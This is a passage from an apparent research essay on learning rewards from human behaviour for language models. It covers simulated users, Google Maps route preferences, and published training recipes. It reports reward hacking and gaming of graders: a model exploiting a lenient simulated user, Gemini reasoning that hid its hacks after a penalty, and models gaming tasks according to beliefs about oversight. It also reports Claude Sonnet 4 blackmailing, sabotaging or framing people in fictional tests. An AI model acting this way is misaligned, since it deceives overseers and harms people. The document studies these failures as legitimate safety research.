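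CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Wu, Galley and colleagues, also trains on simulated future conversations. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, its reward combines task performance, efficiency and engagement, and the tests included writing tasks with real users. Rewarding engagement departs from the assistance game, in which only the user's goal counts, because a user who wants a letter finished quickly gains nothing from a more engaging conversation.

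### Learning to exploit the simulated user

Training can also exploit weaknesses in a simulated user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The reward for each question is how much the answer raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. Asking how the customer wants to pay earned 0.65, because the reply named a gift card that was part of the goal, while asking the customer to confirm the exchange earned −0.05.

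In preliminary runs, the model earned reward by repeatedly asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden instructions, so the model earned reward without learning anything about what was missing. Deng and colleagues replaced the simulator with a stricter one that answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when the question is specific.

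This is reward over-optimisation, with the error in the model of the human instead of the reward function. The reward correctly measured how much the assistant learned about the goal, but a real customer would have revealed less than the simulated one. The strict simulator blocks one trick that the researchers had noticed, but it isn't realistic either, since real people sometimes remember something useful when an assistant asks whether there is anything else.

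*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that use software tools. An agent trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied earned high rewards in training but got worse with other simulators. It had apparently learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that one simulator. Making the simulator's replies more random largely prevented this. Testing an assistant with simulators it never trained on is therefore an easy way to check for the problem. Suh and colleagues found that such testing also exposed the weakness of their role-playing simulators.

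With the strict simulator, Deng and colleagues' question-asker raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. For the agent they used in training, the rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%, or about two more tasks in each of two small test sets. That agent reached only 18% even when it had the user's complete instructions from the start. It failed mostly because it couldn't do the tasks, which asking more questions would not have fixed.

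### Planning, the human model and the reward

The table compares what these systems do with the main parts of an assistance game.

| System | Human model | Belief about the goal | Planning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Recorded habits plus search | A probability for each block | Tree search during training | Progress towards the true blueprint |
| Assistants of Suh and colleagues | Language model, prompted or fine-tuned on real users | Implicit | None | Judges who know the user's intent |
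| REVOIR | Prompted language model | Weighted guesses | One step ahead | The model's own scores for each guess |
| Image assistant | Prompted model that knows the full description | Implicit | None | Share of missing details recovered |
| Steerable clarification | Prompted model that knows the intended meaning | Implicit | None | Accuracy minus the cost of questions and words |
| Customer-service questions | Strict prompted model | Probability of the true goal, used for the reward | None | Increase in that probability |

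Planning was mostly not an obstacle in these language experiments, although it was in Minecraft and the hardness results suggest that it should be in general. Three of the trained assistants learned with ordinary reinforcement learning, using close relatives of the PPO algorithm that failed in Minecraft. A likely reason is that a pretrained language model already makes reasonable guesses about what people want, whereas the Minecraft network started from scratch. The conversations were also short, with at most 15 questions. None of the experiments tested longer tasks, such as a day of work on a codebase, where an agent might need to ask something in the first minute that only matters hours later.

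The human model is currently the more serious bottleneck. The best evidence comes from Suh and colleagues, who changed only the simulated user and found that this determined whether real people noticed any improvement. Their results also give some reason to expect progress with scale, since larger simulators helped once they had learned from real users. The leading laboratories have far more conversations to learn from than WildChat contains. However, old conversations show how people behaved with older assistants, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the WildChat training data. People may ask for different things and tolerate different mistakes when an assistant can do a day's work.

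The reward looks like less of a problem mainly because the researchers chose tasks whose goals they could write down, such as a blueprint, a photograph or a known answer. Suh and colleagues came closest to open-ended requests, but they used a language model's summary of what a user had typed as the "true" intent. That summary is itself inferred from behaviour, so it leaves out anything the user cared about but never mentioned. A better simulated user wouldn't fix this, because the simulator and the judges work from the same summary.

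## Evidence from deployed systems and published training recipes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has already worked on a very large problem outside language. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and Google used the result in its navigation service. Their road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment, compared with a little over 300,000 in the Pittsburgh taxi study. They believed theirs was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

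### What drivers want from a route

The method starts from the maximum-entropy model, which sums over every route to the destination and recalculates the value of every segment after each adjustment of the reward. On a map of the whole world, even fitting the road data into memory for one adjustment looked infeasible. Barnes and colleagues made four changes:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each one in parallel.
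- They compressed the map by merging any segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, and by splitting junctions that have many exits so that the tables hold fewer empty entries. Training ran 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on route quality.
- They started each calculation from a better guess. The classical version starts at the destination and spreads outwards one segment at a time. Theirs starts from the best single route from every segment, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. This made training 16% faster.
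- They limited the expensive part. Their model assumes that a driver chooses noisily over the next ten steps and takes the best route after that. Training was 70% faster than with the classical method, and accuracy was slightly higher.

The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It matched the driver's route exactly on 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that uses predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report the relative gain as 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. The new algorithm contributed little of this gain. It beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and Barnes and colleagues counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

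Most of the gain came from making the reward model larger, as results for car trips in nine test cities show.

| Reward | Parameters in the worldwide version | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A learned adjustment for every road link | 360 million | 49.3% |
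| Neural network plus adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% |

Each adjustment corrects the reward for an individual road segment. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers go straight through. IRL learned a bonus for that segment which cancelled the hand-written reward's mistaken penalty. However, an adjustment learned for one road doesn't help with a road that nobody in the data has driven on. A language model almost never processes the same text twice, so its reward has to generalise from features, and the neural network that did this for roads gained less than four points over the baseline.

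Route finding also favours rewards over imitation in a way that text doesn't. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies for 200 million road segments would need about 4 × 10^16 entries, one for every pair of location and destination. A reward needs only one number per segment. Google can compute those numbers once, store them, and run a fast search for the best route for each request. Barnes and colleagues ruled out learning a policy directly for these reasons and didn't test it, so their gains are over a hand-tuned reward and other IRL methods. A language model, by contrast, takes the request as input, so one policy covers every prompt. Text also has no equivalent of a shortest-path algorithm, so turning a reward into a good essay takes sampling or a reinforcement-learning run.

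It is harder to tell how well the learned reward reflects users' preferences. All the trips come from people who had navigation switched on, and many of them were presumably following Google's suggested routes. If so, their trips partly reflect the old reward. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops or poor GPS data, but they still expect the model to have learned some rewards that don't match what users want.

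### Where the largest language models get their rewards

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) reviews training recipes from 2022 to early 2026. Nathan Lambert helped build the open Tülu and Olmo models. He describes two sources of reward, one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the other in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Demonstrations have a separate role in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

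The role of demonstrations has grown. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF standard in 2022, used about 10,000 demonstrations and 100,000 comparisons. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million of each, followed by RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Developers therefore collected about a hundred times as many demonstrations but did not add a stage that infers a reward from them. Lambert describes more computation going into every stage and a shift towards RLVR. Lambert also says that human preferences are still used but are no longer the industry's central focus, and that AI models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give.

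Training with checkable rewards has also continued to improve models as runs get longer. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 trained with reinforcement learning for about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and its scores were still rising when the team stopped. The run took about 17 GPU-years, 12 times as much GPU time as the Google Maps model, though the chips may differ. A laboratory that can still improve its model by training longer with the same checker has little reason to build an adversarial judge for the same task.

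Anthropic has published some details of how it trains Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions a preference model for RLHF, a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks, and language-model judges that filter training examples. Anthropic also relies on a written standard, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude's character. With a written standard, developers state what they want and then have to build rewards that agree with it. Kutasov and colleagues list building such rewards among the unsolved problems.

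None of these accounts describes fitting a reward to demonstrations and then training a language model on that reward, or training a judge and a policy against each other. This is only weak evidence that no leading laboratory does either, because companies publish only parts of their recipes and an overview like Lambert's can't cover every stage of every model. A laboratory could easily be using an adversarial judge for creative writing, for example, without disclosing it. The accounts do show that developers don't openly discuss IRL from demonstrations as a standard stage, as they do SFT, RLHF and RLVR.

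### Whether RLHF already settles the question

Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which would mean that IRL reached the largest models years ago. But their survey also sorts methods by the data they learn from, and there it lists IRL under recorded behaviour and RLHF and DPO separately, under preferences.

With RLHF, developers can fit a large network to human judgements, use it to score rollouts from a frontier model, and end up with a better product. IRL from demonstrations needs most of the same components, so computational demands alone are unlikely to rule it out.

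Standard RLHF uses a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show that adversarial training would be stable on a frontier model. It also provides no evidence about how safeguards for a co-trained judge, such as replay buffers and update gates, would work at that size. Iterative DPO, which Sun and van der Schaar describe as an online variant, is a little closer to adversarial training because it uses fresh outputs as the model changes, but it still relies on someone to say which output is better.

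The data differ too. When people compare two of a model's answers, they give information about what the model currently does, including its mistakes, and they can compare new answers as it improves. A demonstration shows one answer that somebody considered good, and the judge has to infer what is wrong with the model's answers. Once the model writes better answers than the demonstrator, a judge that always scores the demonstration higher pushes training toward worse answers. Comparisons can remain useful past that point, as long as people can still tell which answer is better.

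Wide use also does not show that the learned reward is right. Lambert names over-optimisation as the main difficulty of RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues give a more specific example from Claude. They tried selecting training examples in which a model acting as an agent behaves ethically under pressure by the score of the preference model used for RLHF. This worked worse than asking a language model to check the behaviour. They think the preference model was badly calibrated about how to behave in such situations. This looks like a production system in which a reward inferred in one setting was wrong in another, a risk that follows from the theory in an earlier section.

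If the broad definition counts DPO as IRL because its policy implies a reward, it should also count SFT, and "IRL scales" would then be true of practically every language model in use. The broad definition also fits current practice less well than it fitted InstructGPT. When an AI model compares responses using written principles, the reward comes mainly from those principles and how the model interprets them, and very little comes from observing what people choose.

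### Demonstrations without an inferred reward

Developers can also get more out of demonstrations by writing better ones. Kutasov and colleagues worked on a serious failure of Claude 4. In fictional tests, the model acted as an agent that could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average. The researchers tried to lower that rate with SFT on several sets of examples.

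| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons for behaving well | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In both the second and third rows, the training examples show the model never doing what the scenario tempts it to do. To get the better examples, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged the model to think about its values, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers explain why the model refuses. Training on these explanations lowered the rate much further, although the model had already seen thousands of examples of the right action.

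IRL is meant to recover the reason for an action from the action itself. But ten thousand scenarios in which a model declines to blackmail an engineer are consistent with both a reward for honesty and a reward for avoiding one kind of plot. Explanations of why the model declines help show which reward the developer means, and SFT can use them without computing a reward.

The advice examples generalised best. In these, the user faces the dilemma, for instance because breaking a rule would achieve something reasonable, and the model only gives advice. Although these examples are quite different from the tests, three million tokens of them reduced misconduct on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training directly on scenarios like the tests had reduced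 misconduct on the tests but not on separate automated audits.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the example advice itself, without needing a stronger teacher, then reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The constitution takes the place of the better demonstrator or inferred reward in IRL, because it gives the model a standard for improving its own answers.

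In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which improved behaviour further.

These experiments did not compare the techniques with IRL. Nobody trained a judge on the same examples, and such a judge might also learn from the explanations. The rate is already near 1%, so a comparison would need harder tests to show a difference. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small and mid-sized Claude models. They have applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how the effects change with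 scale.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash models given only the SFT stage of the Gemini recipe behaved very similarly to the finished products. The researchers compared them on a range of safety tests, including how often they refused harmless requests and how often they cheated on a programming task. The result surprised the team, and they now plan to intervene at the SFT stage.

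One reading is that demonstrations can instill most of the intended behavior without any reward. A commenter on the post suggested instead that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may not be very good. The experiment shows only that the later stages changed little, which is consistent with both readings. Rewards may also have shaped the demonstrations indirectly, if earlier models trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of them. The researchers warn against applying the finding to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

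Both companies' results suggest that an IRL method has to beat SFT on carefully written demonstrations. Most of the experiments in the earlier sections compared IRL with SFT on whatever demonstrations were available, so part of IRL's measured advantage might disappear if someone first put the same effort into the data. But writing reasons into an example works only when somebody can state them. Anthropic could explain why blackmail is wrong, but a developer who wants a model to write like a good novelist, or to choose research problems like a good mathematician, may have plenty of examples and no useful explanation of what makes them good.

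### When models learn to satisfy the grader

SFT on better examples doesn't remove the need for rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are no replacement for good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

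Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's safety documentation. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much hacking increased, the number of these silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

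The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a similar Google run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

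A judge trained on demonstrations could cause the same problem even if no one makes a mistake. Expert reasoning seldom contains a sentence like "I could just hard-code the expected output". A judge that reads the policy's reasoning next to the expert's would learn that such sentences come from the policy, and it would lower the reward for writing them. The policy could avoid this penalty by giving up the shortcut or just by omitting the sentence, and omitting the sentence is easier. Methods that score expert reasoning token by token, such as R-AIRL and rePIRL, carry this risk. RAL and RARO show the judge only the final answers, which seems safer for developers who want to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

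An answer-only judge might help against reward hacking. Human programmers don't usually write solutions that recognise the test cases, so a program that does differs from the demonstrations, and a judge can mark it down even if it passes every test. Damani and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they combined a judge with a deliberately flawed checker.

This may not hold up in a frontier model. Their experiment used a number puzzle, where a cheating answer is fairly easy to recognise. In a large codebase, a careful hack may look just like ordinary work, and a judge can't detect it from the text, just as RAL's judge couldn't tell whether an experiment on mice had taken place. More capable models also seem to take account of who is grading them. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight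 and the grader's capability. A judge trained on demonstrations is also a grader, so a model may still cheat in ways it expects the judge to miss.

The demonstrations would also have to cover the tasks where hacking occurs. Increasingly, these are tasks in which an agent uses tools for hours, and there are far fewer complete records of experts doing such work than good short answers. For now, the most promising use of an inferred reward against hacking is probably the one Damani and colleagues tested, where the checker still determines whether an answer is right.
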